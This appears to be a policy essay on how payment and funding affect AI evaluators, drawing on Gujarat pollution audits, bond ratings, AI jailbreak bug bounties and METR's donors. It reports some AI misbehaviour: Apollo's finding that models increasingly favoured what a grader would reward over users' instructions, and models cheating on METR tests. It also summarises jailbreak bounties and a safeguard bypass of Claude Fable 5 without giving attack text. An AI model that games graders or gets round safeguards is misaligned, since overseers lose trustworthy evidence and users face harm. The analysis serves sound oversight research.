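On the day Anthropic announced the Accenture agreement, more than 100 researchers, practitioners and leaders of organisations published an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The signatories included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and Transluce's chief executive, Jacob Steinhardt. They asked that no payment or other reward depend on the findings, that developers neither own nor govern the evaluators, and that evaluators have no "other significant commercial business" with the developers they work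 inside. They did not ask evaluators to refuse fees.

Accenture would have trouble meeting that last condition, since a joint business group and 30,000 staff trained on a developer's products are hard to call insignificant. But the condition also rules out most of the large firms that sell AI services, even though they could build up an evaluation workforce quickly.

The letter also calls for protection against retaliation, including funding arrangements that assure evaluators they will keep their funding after an unflattering report. In the worked example, such a report would then barely reduce the chance of renewal. A long contract that the developer couldn't cancel because of a finding would help for a while, but the worry about renewal would return as the contract neared its end. Having someone other than the developer pay would be a more lasting solution.

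The signatories cite AEF-1, a standard published by the AI Evaluator Forum, as an example of how to codify conditions of this kind, and note its early adoption by METR, SecureBio and Transluce. Transluce plans to use AEF-1 in its final report on the OpenAI pilot to document the conditions it worked under, which readers could then consider when judging the findings. A contract that makes its own terms confidential would hinder this kind of disclosure unless the developer gave permission.

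*Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026, proposes limiting an auditor's reliance on any one client. If the evaluator in the example had a total annual income of $1.25 million, the expected loss of $900,000 would be 72% of that income. If its income were $10 million, the loss would be 9%, and the evaluator could more easily bear it and report honestly.

Such a limit is hard to meet in a small market. An auditor that can take at most 20% of its income from one client needs at least five clients, and at 10% it needs at least ten. There aren't ten developers competing at the frontier, so an auditor specializing in frontier models would also need income from governments, customers or donors, or from auditing less advanced models. Having several developers as clients protects an auditor if one of them retaliates, but if they all prefer lenient audits, a strict auditor could lose several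 contracts at once.

### Audits that the law requires

Under the voluntary arrangements above, a developer that expects a harsh audit can choose not to buy one. Illinois SB 315 requires developers to buy audits. In schemes for licensed private verifiers, a public authority decides which firms may do the work. Connecticut's pilot also does this, but it encourages developers to seek certification by giving it some value in court, rather than requiring it.

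Legally requiring developers to buy audits would help with missing tests, because steady demand would let auditors write tasks and hire staff before a particular model arrived. More developers would also have to pay, so fewer could leave the cost to others, and auditors could more easily meet a limit on how much they rely on one client.

The duty reduces bias much less if the developer still chooses its auditor. In the worked example, the developer could no longer drop the audit, but it could give the contract to another auditor, and the strict auditor would lose the same $900,000. Approving more auditors could make this worse, because an unhappy developer would have more auditors to switch to. A single approved auditor would remove the threat of switching, but it would have little reason to keep its prices low or its methods current.

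Licensing can help if the regulator checks the auditors' work. Suppose that losing its licence would cost an auditor $5 million, and that the regulator re-examines one audit in four and always recognises a softened conclusion. Softening would then cost the auditor an expected $1.25 million, more than the $900,000 it would save. A real regulator would miss some cases, and it would need much of the auditor's expertise and access to catch the rest. That would cost public money, even though developers paid for the original audits. Alternatively, the regulator could assign the auditors itself, so that developers paid for audits without choosing the auditors.

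If passing an audit has legal value, developers also have a stronger reason to find out the questions in advance. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot of a technical way to prevent this, in which the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with unused questions from a safety benchmark. The encrypted questions and the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) went into a secure computing environment at Google that kept both confidential. AVERI alone decrypted and graded the answers. This method hides the questions from the developer, but it can't prevent an auditor from choosing easy ones or writing a lenient report.

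### Unwelcome findings by paid evaluators

Apollo has published several findings that OpenAI might have preferred to keep private. In 2024 it tested OpenAI's o1 model before release. According to Apollo Research's *18-month update* (2024), it published its own paper, with additional results, alongside OpenAI's account of the model, and the press covered the findings widely. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) summarises later work with OpenAI, which found that as reinforcement learning progressed, models could increasingly favour what a grader seemed likely to reward, even over users' instructions or the stated preferences of OpenAI's leadership.

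Apollo has also criticised the terms of its current pilot. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported in December that Apollo said OpenAI had narrowed the project. Researchers at Nightingale said the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding. Apollo could speak openly because it had negotiated the right to explain the conditions and limitations of its work.

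These cases are good evidence that an evaluator can criticise a developer that is likely to be paying it. They are weaker evidence of how often payment leads an evaluator to hold back. Apollo's published fee policy dates from 2025, so OpenAI may not have paid for the o1 tests. The later research was a joint project, and a developer that publishes its own models' faults can gain useful knowledge and a reputation for openness. Reporting that a finished product was too dangerous to sell would be a much harder test of an evaluator's independence.

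The published cases also don't show how many findings went unpublished. Suppose two groups of evaluators, one paid by developers and one not, each make ten alarming discoveries. The group paid by developers publishes six, and the other group publishes nine. An outsider who reads the six reports could reasonably admire the first group's candour without knowing about the other four discoveries. The outsider also wouldn't know what both groups failed to discover because a developer had set a narrow scope or hired someone else.

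Comparing paid evaluators with unpaid ones doesn't show the effect of payment alone. METR takes no fees, yet its need for developers' cooperation still affected what it published. Evaluators who refuse fees may also differ from those who accept them in their expertise, access and the questions they study. To isolate the effect of payment, researchers would need similar auditors to examine similar firms under different payment rules, as they did with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat.

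## Pollution audits in Gujarat and US bond ratings: two cases where the payer changed

In Gujarat, researchers randomly selected some factories to lose the right to choose and pay their own pollution auditors. In the United States, the rating agencies Moody's and Standard and Poor's (S&P) switched from charging investors to charging the companies whose bonds they rated, four years apart. Both changes let researchers compare testers who did the same work under different payment rules.

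### Factories that hired their own auditors

The High Court of Gujarat set up the state's pollution audit system in 1996. *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes how it worked. Plants with high pollution potential had to submit a yearly audit to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. Each plant in the study hired and paid a private audit firm, whose staff visited the plant three times a year to measure pollutants in its air emissions and wastewater.

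The system had safeguards on paper. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify an auditor that filed inaccurate reports.

Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000. At that price, some auditors were presumably inventing readings. The regulator expected the reports to be inaccurate and reviewed them mostly as a formality.

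### The experiment

The researchers worked with the regulator in the regions around Gujarat's two largest cities, Ahmedabad and Surat. Of the 473 plants in their sample, 233 moved to a new audit system for 2009 and 2010, and 240 stayed on the old one.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant | A central pool of money raised for the study |
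| Average fee | About 24,000 rupees | 45,000 rupees |
| Repeat checks | None that auditors knew about | 20% of readings |
| Reward for accuracy | None | A bonus in the second year |

For the repeat checks, staff from engineering colleges visited plants unannounced, typically about ten days after the auditor, and measured the same pollutants at the same places. In the second year, the researchers used these checks to set auditors' pay. For each pollutant, they calculated

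(auditor's reading − checker's reading) ÷ standard deviation of the checkers' readings

Dividing by the standard deviation, which measures how widely readings vary, puts different pollutants on one scale. The researchers averaged the results for water and air separately, then averaged those two figures to score each auditor. A score of zero meant no average difference from the checks. Auditors gained nothing by exaggerating pollution, because their pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

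Near the end of the second year, the colleges also checked a sample of plants on the old system without warning the auditors. The colleges found 56% of readings within the legal limits, but the auditors had reported about 85%. By this measure, auditors had falsely reported 29% of readings as compliant. Under the new system, they falsely reported about 5%, roughly 80% less.

Auditors under the old system often reported readings just below the limit. For airborne particles, they placed 73% of plants between 75% and 100% of the limit, while the checkers found only 19% there. The new system reduced this bunching but didn't end it. Auditors still placed 39% of plants in that range, while the checkers found 14%.

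About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants on the new system than at the others. A few very dirty plants on the old system account for part of this difference. It shrank to 0.11 when Duflo and colleagues capped the highest 1% of readings, though they give reasons to think the extreme readings were genuine.

The improvement came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limits barely changed. The way the regulator penalised plants probably explains this. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where a reading was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% where it was less than one and a half times the limit. Honest audits seem to have changed behaviour mainly where a bad report was likely to bring a severe penalty.

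### Four changes at once

The researchers introduced the new system as a package, and the sample was too small to test each part separately, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of who paid. *Outsider Oversight* (2022), a paper on AI audits, describes the trial as showing that audits were more accurate when a common pool paid the auditors. Audits were more accurate under the package as a whole, but the other changes may be responsible for the improvement.

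Higher pay alone was probably not enough to make auditors report honestly, though the evidence is indirect. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at the plants under the new one. If extra income simply made auditors more honest, their reports should have improved at both sets of plants. The raise also averaged 21,000 rupees, while Duflo and colleagues estimate that doing the work properly cost an extra 26,000, so many auditors could have earned more by keeping the new fee and still inventing readings.

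The accuracy bonus probably helped. Reported pollution had been falling at plants on the new system, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when the bonus began. The researchers did not randomise the bonus, so this inference assumes that nothing else changed at those plants then. Auditors under the new system reported more pollution from the beginning, so the other three parts had some effect without the bonus. But the 80% fall in false reports was measured at the end of the second year, when all four parts were in place.

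The evidence on repeat checks is weaker. Auditors whose readings had recently been checked became more accurate at plants on the old system, perhaps because they realised checks could happen there too.

The data don't separate the effect of random assignment from that of the central pool. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depended on one another. If plants could choose which auditor the pool paid, they could still shop for a lenient one. Random assignment would do little if the fee didn't cover the work, and without checks a plant could bribe whichever auditor it was assigned.

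Gujarat later went back to charging the plants but kept random assignment. According to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from J-PAL, a research network that runs randomised trials, the state introduced software in 2015 that assigns auditors automatically, and plants pay a fixed cost. J-PAL's announcement, *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*, adds that the auditors' work must be double-checked. In this version of client-pays, the client can't choose the auditor or control the price. It costs the state less than a public pool, but J-PAL's accuracy figures come from the original experiment and don't measure how well audits worked once plants were paying again.

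India has since adopted national rules that assign registered environmental auditors at random (Vision IAS, *Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, 2025). Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* argues that gaps in transparency and in the division of authority could undermine the auditors' credibility.

### When S&P began charging issuers

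A bond rating is an agency's judgement of how likely the issuer (the company or government borrowing the money) is to repay. A higher rating usually lets the issuer borrow at a lower interest rate. Moody's began charging issuers in 1970, while S&P kept charging investors until July 1974.

Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, used this gap to study corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. Looking at S&P's ratings alone would have proved little, because companies might have become safer or riskier after 1974. But Moody's rated the same bonds and was charging issuers throughout the period. So the researchers could compare the gap between the two agencies before and after S&P switched:

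(S&P − Moody's, after July 1974) − (S&P − Moody's, before July 1974)

A change in the bonds themselves should have moved both agencies' ratings, so it would roughly cancel out when the two are compared. Before the switch, S&P rated the same bonds lower than Moody's did. Afterwards, S&P's ratings rose to match Moody's. The average rise was about a fifth of a rating category, equivalent to moving one bond in five up by a full category. This rise cut the interest rate by about 0.1 percentage points, which saved an issuer about $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars.

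The rise was also uneven. Jiang and colleagues report in their abstract that S&P gave higher ratings only to bonds that posed a greater conflict of interest, meaning those with higher expected fees or lower credit quality. This pattern fits S&P trying to please its new customers, since a general change in its standards in 1974 would more likely have raised ratings for all bonds.

But a higher rating can also be more accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) studied the same switches and found that agencies became relatively better at predicting defaults, and predicted them earlier, once issuers were paying. It suggests that a paying issuer shares more private information with the agency. If so, S&P's earlier ratings may have been too low because it lacked that information. This could also explain why ratings rose unevenly, since an agency may have the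 most to learn from issuers that look weak from outside.

Evidence from later decades makes it harder to accept the innocent explanation as complete. *Did Going Public Impair Moody's Credit Ratings?*, by Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou, found that Moody's became more generous than S&P after it sold shares to the public in 2000, especially towards clients that posed a greater conflict of interest. The paper found little evidence that the higher ratings were more informative. Issuers paid for ratings both before and after the share sale, but Moody's now had outside shareholders who wanted revenue.

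Selling other services to a client can also create a conflict of interest. Money and Banking's *Credit ratings and conflicts of interest* describes research by Baghai and Becker in India, where regulators began requiring rating agencies in 2010 to disclose whether they sold other services to the issuers they rated. Agencies that sold such services gave ratings 0.3 notches higher (a notch is one step on the rating scale). Accenture's consulting work on Claude creates the same kind of conflict.

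### Ratings paid for by investors

Charging investors for ratings gives rating agencies customers who lose money when a rating is too generous, but investors can want a wrong rating too. Those who already own a bond gain if its rating rises, and those betting against it gain if the rating falls.

Three business professors, Leo Tang, Marietta Peytcheva and Pei Li, tested for conflicts of interest in investor-paid ratings by asking graduate business students to act as rating analysts. In *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018), they report that the students gave a company higher ratings when an important client of the agency had invested in it, and lower ratings when that client was betting against it. The bias was smaller when the company's other investors were sophisticated. The students had no salary or reputation at stake, so the experiment points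 to a possible bias but doesn't measure its size in practice.

Evidence from a real agency supports this. *Conflicts of interest in subscriber-paid credit ratings* (2024) examined Egan-Jones, which relied mainly on subscriptions from institutional investors. When more of its clients had invested in a company, its ratings of that company were more optimistic, less accurate and slower to fall. The study suggests that Egan-Jones favored these companies to protect its subscription income, because generous ratings let institutions buy riskier bonds with higher expected returns. In 2013 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, sanctioned Egan-Jones for falsely stating that it did not know its subscribers' positions.

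Charging investors instead of issuers therefore changed which errors were profitable for rating agencies. An AI evaluator could face the same problem with any funder who has a strong interest in the result, including one who would prefer an alarming result.

### Applying the results to AI testing

The Gujarat effect probably wouldn't be the same size in AI testing. Gujarat's auditors often sold reports for less than the cost of taking the measurements, whereas AI evaluators have published detailed and sometimes unwelcome findings. But evaluators chosen by the developer they test still have the same incentive to please their client.

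Gujarat's experience also casts doubt on safeguards that leave this choice unchanged. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends public registers of conflicts, limits on non-audit services and cooling-off periods for staff who move between auditors and developers. The Indian data on ratings support the limit on non-audit services. But Gujarat's old system had certification, rotation and penalties for false reports, and auditors still misreported 29% of readings while nobody was checking.

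Random assignment is harder with few testers. In Gujarat, 42 audit firms worked in the first year and 34 in the second, all certified to do roughly the same job. AI evaluators specialise, so a random draw could send a biosecurity group to study scheming, and a draw limited to suitable specialists might include only one or two groups. Even a draw between two would remove the reward for leniency if the developer couldn't reject either one, but under voluntary testing the developer can do so by refusing access.

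Another approach, suggested in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024), a catalogue of AI risks and safeguards, would avoid the draw by giving early access to a group of outside auditors whom the developer did not select. The auditors might differ enough in their errors and loyalties to expose one another's, though using several would multiply the cost. If a regulator did assign a single evaluator, the assignment should probably last several years, since Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn about its client, as an embedded evaluator certainly does.

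Having few developers also makes it hard to limit an evaluator's reliance on any one of them. US rules forbid a registered bond rating agency to rate for a client that supplied 10% or more of its net revenue in the previous year. The SEC temporarily exempted two agencies entering a market with few issuers, to give them time to find more clients. In March 2026, it refused to exempt Egan-Jones, which had a wide choice of other customers (SEC, 2026). An AI regulator could adopt a similar limit and similar exemptions, but the exemptions might have to last as long as there are only a few frontier developers.

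The SEC also worried that Egan-Jones gave many of its ratings only to the client that ordered them, which made problems harder for others to notice. Problems in confidential AI evaluations are harder to notice for the same reason.

AI testing has no agreed pass mark, so evaluators can't nudge a model's result just under the limit, but outsiders also lose a way to detect bias. In Gujarat, the cluster of readings just below the pollution limits was a warning sign even before anyone checked them. A lenient AI evaluator can instead choose a milder method or more reassuring wording, and outsiders will see nothing odd in the numbers. Bond ratings are a closer comparison because they also rest on judgement, but researchers can eventually check them against defaults across many bonds. There are far fewer frontier models, and checking their assessments the same way could mean waiting for a catastrophe.

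Repeat checks would be affordable. In the worked budget, a second run of the 16-hour tests would cost $560,000, so checking one assessment in five at random would add about $112,000, or 11%, to the average cost of an assessment. Access is a bigger obstacle, because the developer would have to open the same version of the model to a second organisation.

The two organisations could also disagree in good faith. METR's own estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol varied enormously depending on how it counted cheating. A checker may need only the logs to establish whether an evaluator ran the tests it described and recorded the results correctly. Showing that the evaluator's conclusion was wrong is harder. This would also make an accuracy bonus risky, because evaluators could earn it by guessing what the checker would say.

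The bond-rating method may be easier to apply to AI testing than the Gujarat one. If two evaluators assessed the same models on the same questions for several years, and a developer began paying one of them partway through, researchers could check whether the gap between the evaluators' findings changed. OpenAI's paid and unpaid embedded assessors are studying different questions, so a difference between their reports would be weak evidence about the effect of payment.

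## Bug bounties: paying testers for each flaw they find

A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders for finding flaws in a product. Software companies have long used bounties to find security holes, and AI developers now use them to test the safeguards on their models. OpenAI promises its assessors that their pay will never depend on the results, but in its bounty programs a tester who finds nothing usually earns nothing, and a more serious flaw earns more.

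A bounty has a published scope, a scale of rewards, a judge and a rule about disclosure. Anthropic runs a public bounty through HackerOne, a platform that connects companies with security researchers. Under its May 2026 rules, the bounty covers flaws in Anthropic's infrastructure and code. Each report must include a working demonstration, and if several people report the same flaw, Anthropic pays only the first. Anthropic decides at its "sole discretion" whether a vulnerability exists. Researchers may publish what they find only after receiving Anthropic's written confirmation.

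Paying testers for each flaw tempts them to exaggerate, whereas an auditor chosen by its client is tempted to reassure. Exaggeration is easier to control, because the company can try to reproduce a flaw before it pays. But checking takes time, and Wang, Banchio and colleagues (2025) note in *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* that the spread of AI writing tools in 2025 brought an influx of worthless reports, which sometimes severely strained reviewers.

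### Anthropic's bounties for universal jailbreaks

A jailbreak is a prompting method that gets past a model's safeguards. A universal jailbreak works on nearly all the dangerous questions in a field, so it could help a novice through every step of a harmful project. In summer 2024, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for universal jailbreaks of a safeguard system it had not yet released.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a bug bounty in which Anthropic invited 405 of 800 applicants to try to make a model answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 took an active part. Over two months they spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417) and submitted 113 reports, none of which contained a universal jailbreak. Rewards rose with the number of questions answered, and Anthropic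 paid $95,000 in total.

The bounty also exposed a programming error that let some text through after the safeguards had flagged it. But the system Anthropic tested was much too strict to sell, because it would have refused about 44% of ordinary Claude.ai traffic.

In February 2025, Anthropic opened an improved version to the public for a week, with eight questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it. Two days in, Anthropic added prizes of $10,000 for the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. Four participants passed all eight levels on the last two days, one of them with a jailbreak that Anthropic considered universal. Anthropic paid the four $55,000 in total.

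Later that year, Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks of another unreleased version. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports how several designs fared against paid testers. Testers found four universal jailbreaks of an older system, after 27 hours on average, and one of its replacement, after 100 hours. Including less complete attacks, they found 13 serious flaws in 695,000 queries to the older system and two in 226,000 queries to the replacement. The replacement's rate was about half as high, but with so few flaws the difference could easily be due to chance.

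### OpenAI's biological bounties and its public programme

OpenAI has changed the terms of its bio bug bounties several times since July 2025, when it announced *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025), a ten-question challenge for its ChatGPT agent. In August 2025, *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak and $10,000 to the first team to answer all ten questions with several prompts. In April 2026, *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) cut the number of questions to five and again offered $25,000 to the first person to succeed.

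In July, OpenAI (2026) turned this into an ongoing private programme and doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000. Applicants need OpenAI's approval and must sign a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI decides whether to pay smaller amounts for partial successes.

In March, OpenAI (2026) launched a separate Safety Bug Bounty that anyone can apply to. It covers problems such as text from an attacker that hijacks a user's AI agent, but not jailbreaks. The top reward is $7,500, according to Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. OpenAI has also run a contest to find flaws in gpt-oss-20b, a model that anyone can download. More than 600 teams competed for a share of $500,000, according to Holistic AI, one of the winners.

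### Public contests with government judges

The security company Gray Swan runs contests that test several developers' models at once. One ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025. Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge* lists the UK AI Security Institute, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as sponsors of the contest's $171,800 prize pool. Judges came from the UK institute and, towards the end, from the US AI Safety Institute (since renamed CAISI). Testers did not know whose models they were attacking.

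In *Agent Red-Teaming*, Croft reports that nearly 2,000 participants made 1.8 million attempts to attack 22 AI agents and succeeded about 62,000 times. Gray Swan awarded cash to 161 participants. If it paid out the whole prize pool, the average winner received about $1,070, and the sponsors paid less than $3 per successful attack. Testers could also win some prizes by catching a model refusing a harmless request, which showed that its safeguards were too strict.

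NIST reports that CAISI, the UK institute, Gray Swan and several developers have since analysed a contest involving 13 frontier models. In October 2026, Gray Swan and leading AI developers announced another challenge, with $300,000 in prizes.

Contests can also bring in people whom a developer would be unlikely to hire. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* lists the scale and diversity of independent testers among their main strengths. For example, in one test from a 2026 challenge run by Singapore's media and technology regulator, participants took 1.09 hours to get past a model's safeguards in English but succeeded at once in Khmer (IMDA, 2026).

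### What a tester can expect to earn

A tester deciding whether to take part can compare the likely reward with the value of the time it would take:

expected earnings = (chance of success × reward) − (hours × value of an hour)

Suppose an attempt takes 100 hours, as the one universal jailbreak of Anthropic's replacement system did. A specialist's time is worth $150 an hour, the rate METR assumed for skilled work, and a student's is $20. The chances of success below are invented.

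| Tester | Chance of success | Value of time | Expected earnings from a $25,000 reward | Expected earnings from a $50,000 reward |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Leading specialist | 40% | $15,000 | −$5,000 | $5,000 |
| Ordinary specialist | 15% | $15,000 | −$11,250 | −$7,500 |
| Student | 10% | $2,000 | $500 | $3,000 |

A $25,000 bounty attracts the student but not the leading specialist, who is four times as likely to succeed. A $50,000 bounty also attracts the leading specialist, but not the ordinary specialist.

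Competition makes the offer worse for testers if only the first finder gets paid. Against two equally skilled rivals, the leading specialist's chance of finding a jailbreak first falls from 40% to about 26%. Even a $50,000 reward would then leave the specialist with an expected loss of about $1,900. Paying only the first finder also encourages testers to report flaws immediately, which helps the developer fix them sooner.

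Google's experience suggests that higher rewards attract the best testers. In July 2024, Google raised its top reward for security flaws from $31,337 to $101,010. Wang and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, found that reports of exceptional quality rose from 1.5 to 4.7 a month over the next six months. The number of newcomers hardly changed, but a few of them were highly productive, and existing testers shifted towards more valuable flaws. There was no comparable change in Google programmes that kept their old rewards, though Wang and colleagues caution that outside events could explain part of the increase.

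Testers have earned little from AI bounties. Anthropic's first bounty paid about $20 an hour, and its public contest paid about $15. At $150 an hour, the 4,720 hours of testing in the first bounty would have cost $708,000 instead of $95,000. Many participants presumably wanted experience, reputation or work as well as money. The ten best performers in Gray Swan's 2025 contest also won fast-tracked job interviews with the company and the UK institute. A bounty therefore gets a developer many hours of testing for little money, but the testers bear most of the financial risk.

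Payment rules also affect which flaws testers look for and report. Anthropic's first bounty paid for answers with at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give, so testers had little reason to develop a stronger attack. Sharma and colleagues found that the most successful testers mainly exploited weaknesses in the automated grading, not in the safeguards.

OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty requires a hijacking attack to work at least half the time. An attack that works one time in five doesn't qualify, but an attacker who tried it on ten people would have about an 89% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.8¹⁰). A tester who found such an attack wouldn't be paid for the time it took to report it.

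### When nobody claims the reward

An unclaimed reward could mean that the safeguards are strong, that too few good testers took part, or that the testers ran out of time. In one of the later systems that Cunningham and colleagues studied, bounty participants found no universal jailbreak, but expert testers outside the bounty found some, with substantial effort and automated tools. Anthropic then built another version, which no tester fully broke in more than 1,700 hours.

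Hours of testing without a success give only a loose lower bound on how hard a system is to break. If testers found a universal jailbreak every 333 hours on average, or about two months of full-time work for one person, they would still have about a 5% chance of finding none in 1,000 hours. So 1,000 hours without a success can't rule out that rate with 95% confidence. The calculation also assumes that real attackers are no better than the testers.

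An unclaimed bounty may be only weak evidence that a model's safeguards are secure. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it reported that an outside bounty had produced no universal jailbreak of the model's cybersecurity safeguards in over 1,000 hours. However, the UK AI Security Institute had already made progress towards one in a brief initial test.

Amazon researchers then found a narrower way round the safeguards, which got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and show how to exploit one of them. After learning of their report, the US government imposed export controls on 12 June, and Anthropic suspended the model for all users until 1 July, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026) reports that the testing company 0DIN found that 11 known jailbreaks worked on the model at launch.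 0DIN presumably benefits from publicity about jailbreaks, and its count doesn't show how dangerous each one was.

These findings do not contradict the bounty's result, because none was a complete universal jailbreak. But the government considered a narrower flaw serious enough to act on.

### Who decides whether a flaw is serious

Anthropic concluded that the Amazon finding was minor. Its tests showed that less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could produce the same demonstration. That is good evidence that the bypass gave attackers little new ability. But a developer has a strong interest in calling a flaw minor when it may have to withdraw its main product over a serious one. It has the same interest when it judges bounty reports, where calling a flaw minor also saves it the reward.

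Outsiders may be unable to settle such disputes. Kovacs, a journalist at SecurityWeek, describes a separate case in which a researcher claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5. Anthropic concluded that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that the others contained only general information already public.

To make these judgements more consistent, Anthropic has published a draft scale with five levels, from informational to critical. It scores how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's abilities, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone could turn it into an attack and how easily others could discover it. Reviewers may raise the resulting level but not lower it, which leaves less room for leniency. They can still be lenient in the original scores, and a zero for added ability automatically makes a finding informational. Anthropic is developing the scale with Amazon, Microsoft,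 Google and other partners. It has also opened a HackerOne programme for reports of cybersecurity jailbreaks in Fable 5.

Secrecy makes a developer's decisions harder to check. OpenAI has a good reason to keep the details of a biological jailbreak private, since they could help someone cause harm. But the number of testers, the hours they spent and the number of jailbreaks they found would be much less useful to an attacker. If a non-disclosure agreement covers those figures too, the public can't tell whether nobody earned the reward or OpenAI kept a successful attack quiet.

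### From single flaws to overall risk

A bounty, even a fair and open one, can show that somebody got past a safeguard, but not how much the model's answers would help a novice in a laboratory. Hong and colleagues needed a $1.9 million trial to study that. A jailbreak bounty also doesn't test whether a model would act against human control unprompted.

The number of flaws found is also a poor measure of risk, because it depends on how many people looked, how hard they looked and how large the rewards were. Google received more valuable reports after it raised its rewards, but that doesn't mean its products had become less safe. Someone still has to weigh the flaws alongside other evidence, and bounties don't pay for that work.

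### Independent judges, guaranteed fees and legal protection

Gray Swan's 2025 contest avoided having developers judge their own products. Developers supplied part of the prize money, but government experts with no commercial stake in the results judged the entries. A bounty could work the same way, with the developer paying the reward into a separate account and an outside judge deciding when to release it. The judge would also need some say over the bounty's scope, or the developer could exclude the most embarrassing flaws in advance.

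Guaranteed fees could bring in specialists who can't afford to work for nothing. In the worked example, a $7,500 fee would let the ordinary specialist break even at the $50,000 reward. An unclaimed reward would also be more informative, because the organiser could require testers to work a set number of hours and record what they tried. However, twenty such fees would cost $150,000 before any prizes, and some testers might take the money and make little effort. If the developer chose who received the fees, testers would also have a reason to stay on good terms with it, much as paid evaluators do.

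Testers also need protection from legal action, because trying to break into a system can violate its terms of use or the law. Anthropic promises not to sue researchers who follow its rules in good faith, but it decides who has done so. Protection written into law would be more reliable, especially for a tester whose findings the developer disputes.

The same flaw can also affect more than one developer. *FLARE-AI* (2026) calls for a standard way to disclose flaws across AI companies. Anthropic's rules already let researchers report similar vulnerabilities to other organisations. This makes more products safer, but it also lets rivals fix flaws that Anthropic paid someone to find. Contests with several sponsors reduce this free riding because the sponsors share the cost.

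## METR and the donors behind independent evaluators

METR doesn't charge developers for its evaluations, so donors pay most of its costs. In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. An evaluator funded by donations has no fee to lose if it criticises a developer, but its donors can influence which risks it studies and how long it survives. Some of the largest donors to AI safety also hold or have held stakes in the developers.

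### From a $17 million award to $71 million

METR began as a team inside the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and became a separate organisation at the end of 2023. Its first large grant, about $17 million, came from the Audacious Project, a funding initiative at the conference organisation TED. METR's *Updates* lists the grant's announcement under October 2024 and the $71 million under 14 August 2026.

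The $71 million is nearly five times what METR had sought for its three main workstreams in 2026. These are commitments, so some of the money may arrive over several years. METR tells the press that it has about 35 employees, according to *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026). At the $500,000 a year per employee assumed above, they would cost $17.5 million a year, and the commitments would cover about four years. METR plans many new projects, so it will probably spend the money faster. Even so, it can now write tasks before a model arrives and turn down a developer's terms without closing.

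METR names more than a dozen supporters, including the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and pooled funds run by Longview Philanthropy and Effektiv Spenden. It also receives some public money from Britain and the European Union. METR's list doesn't include amounts, so outsiders can't tell whether the donors contribute similar sums or one provides most of the budget. METR also treats some funding information as confidential.

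### What METR's rules exclude

METR doesn't accept money from AI companies or their employees, though this ban doesn't cover free model access. According to METR's *Why donate?*, it can't take donations "made by or at the direction of frontier AI company employees". The words "at the direction of" matter because wealthy people often give through donor-advised funds. These are accounts at a charity, which legally owns the money but usually follows the donor's recommendations. If METR refused only direct gifts, an Anthropic engineer could still put shares into such a fund and recommend a grant to METR.

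As worded, the rule doesn't cover outside investors in a developer or a foundation that owns a developer's shares.

METR also has a conflict-of-interest policy for its assessments, in which it promises to reduce conflicts where possible and disclose the rest in its reports. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) quotes the policy's main test. Staff must write down the full details of any potential conflict, then ask whether a reasonable outsider who read them would have "materially less trust in the assessment". This is a better test than asking staff whether they feel biased, since people are poor judges of that. But METR still has to imagine the outsider's reaction, and the quoted passage concerns the staff who work on an assessment and doesn't mention donors.

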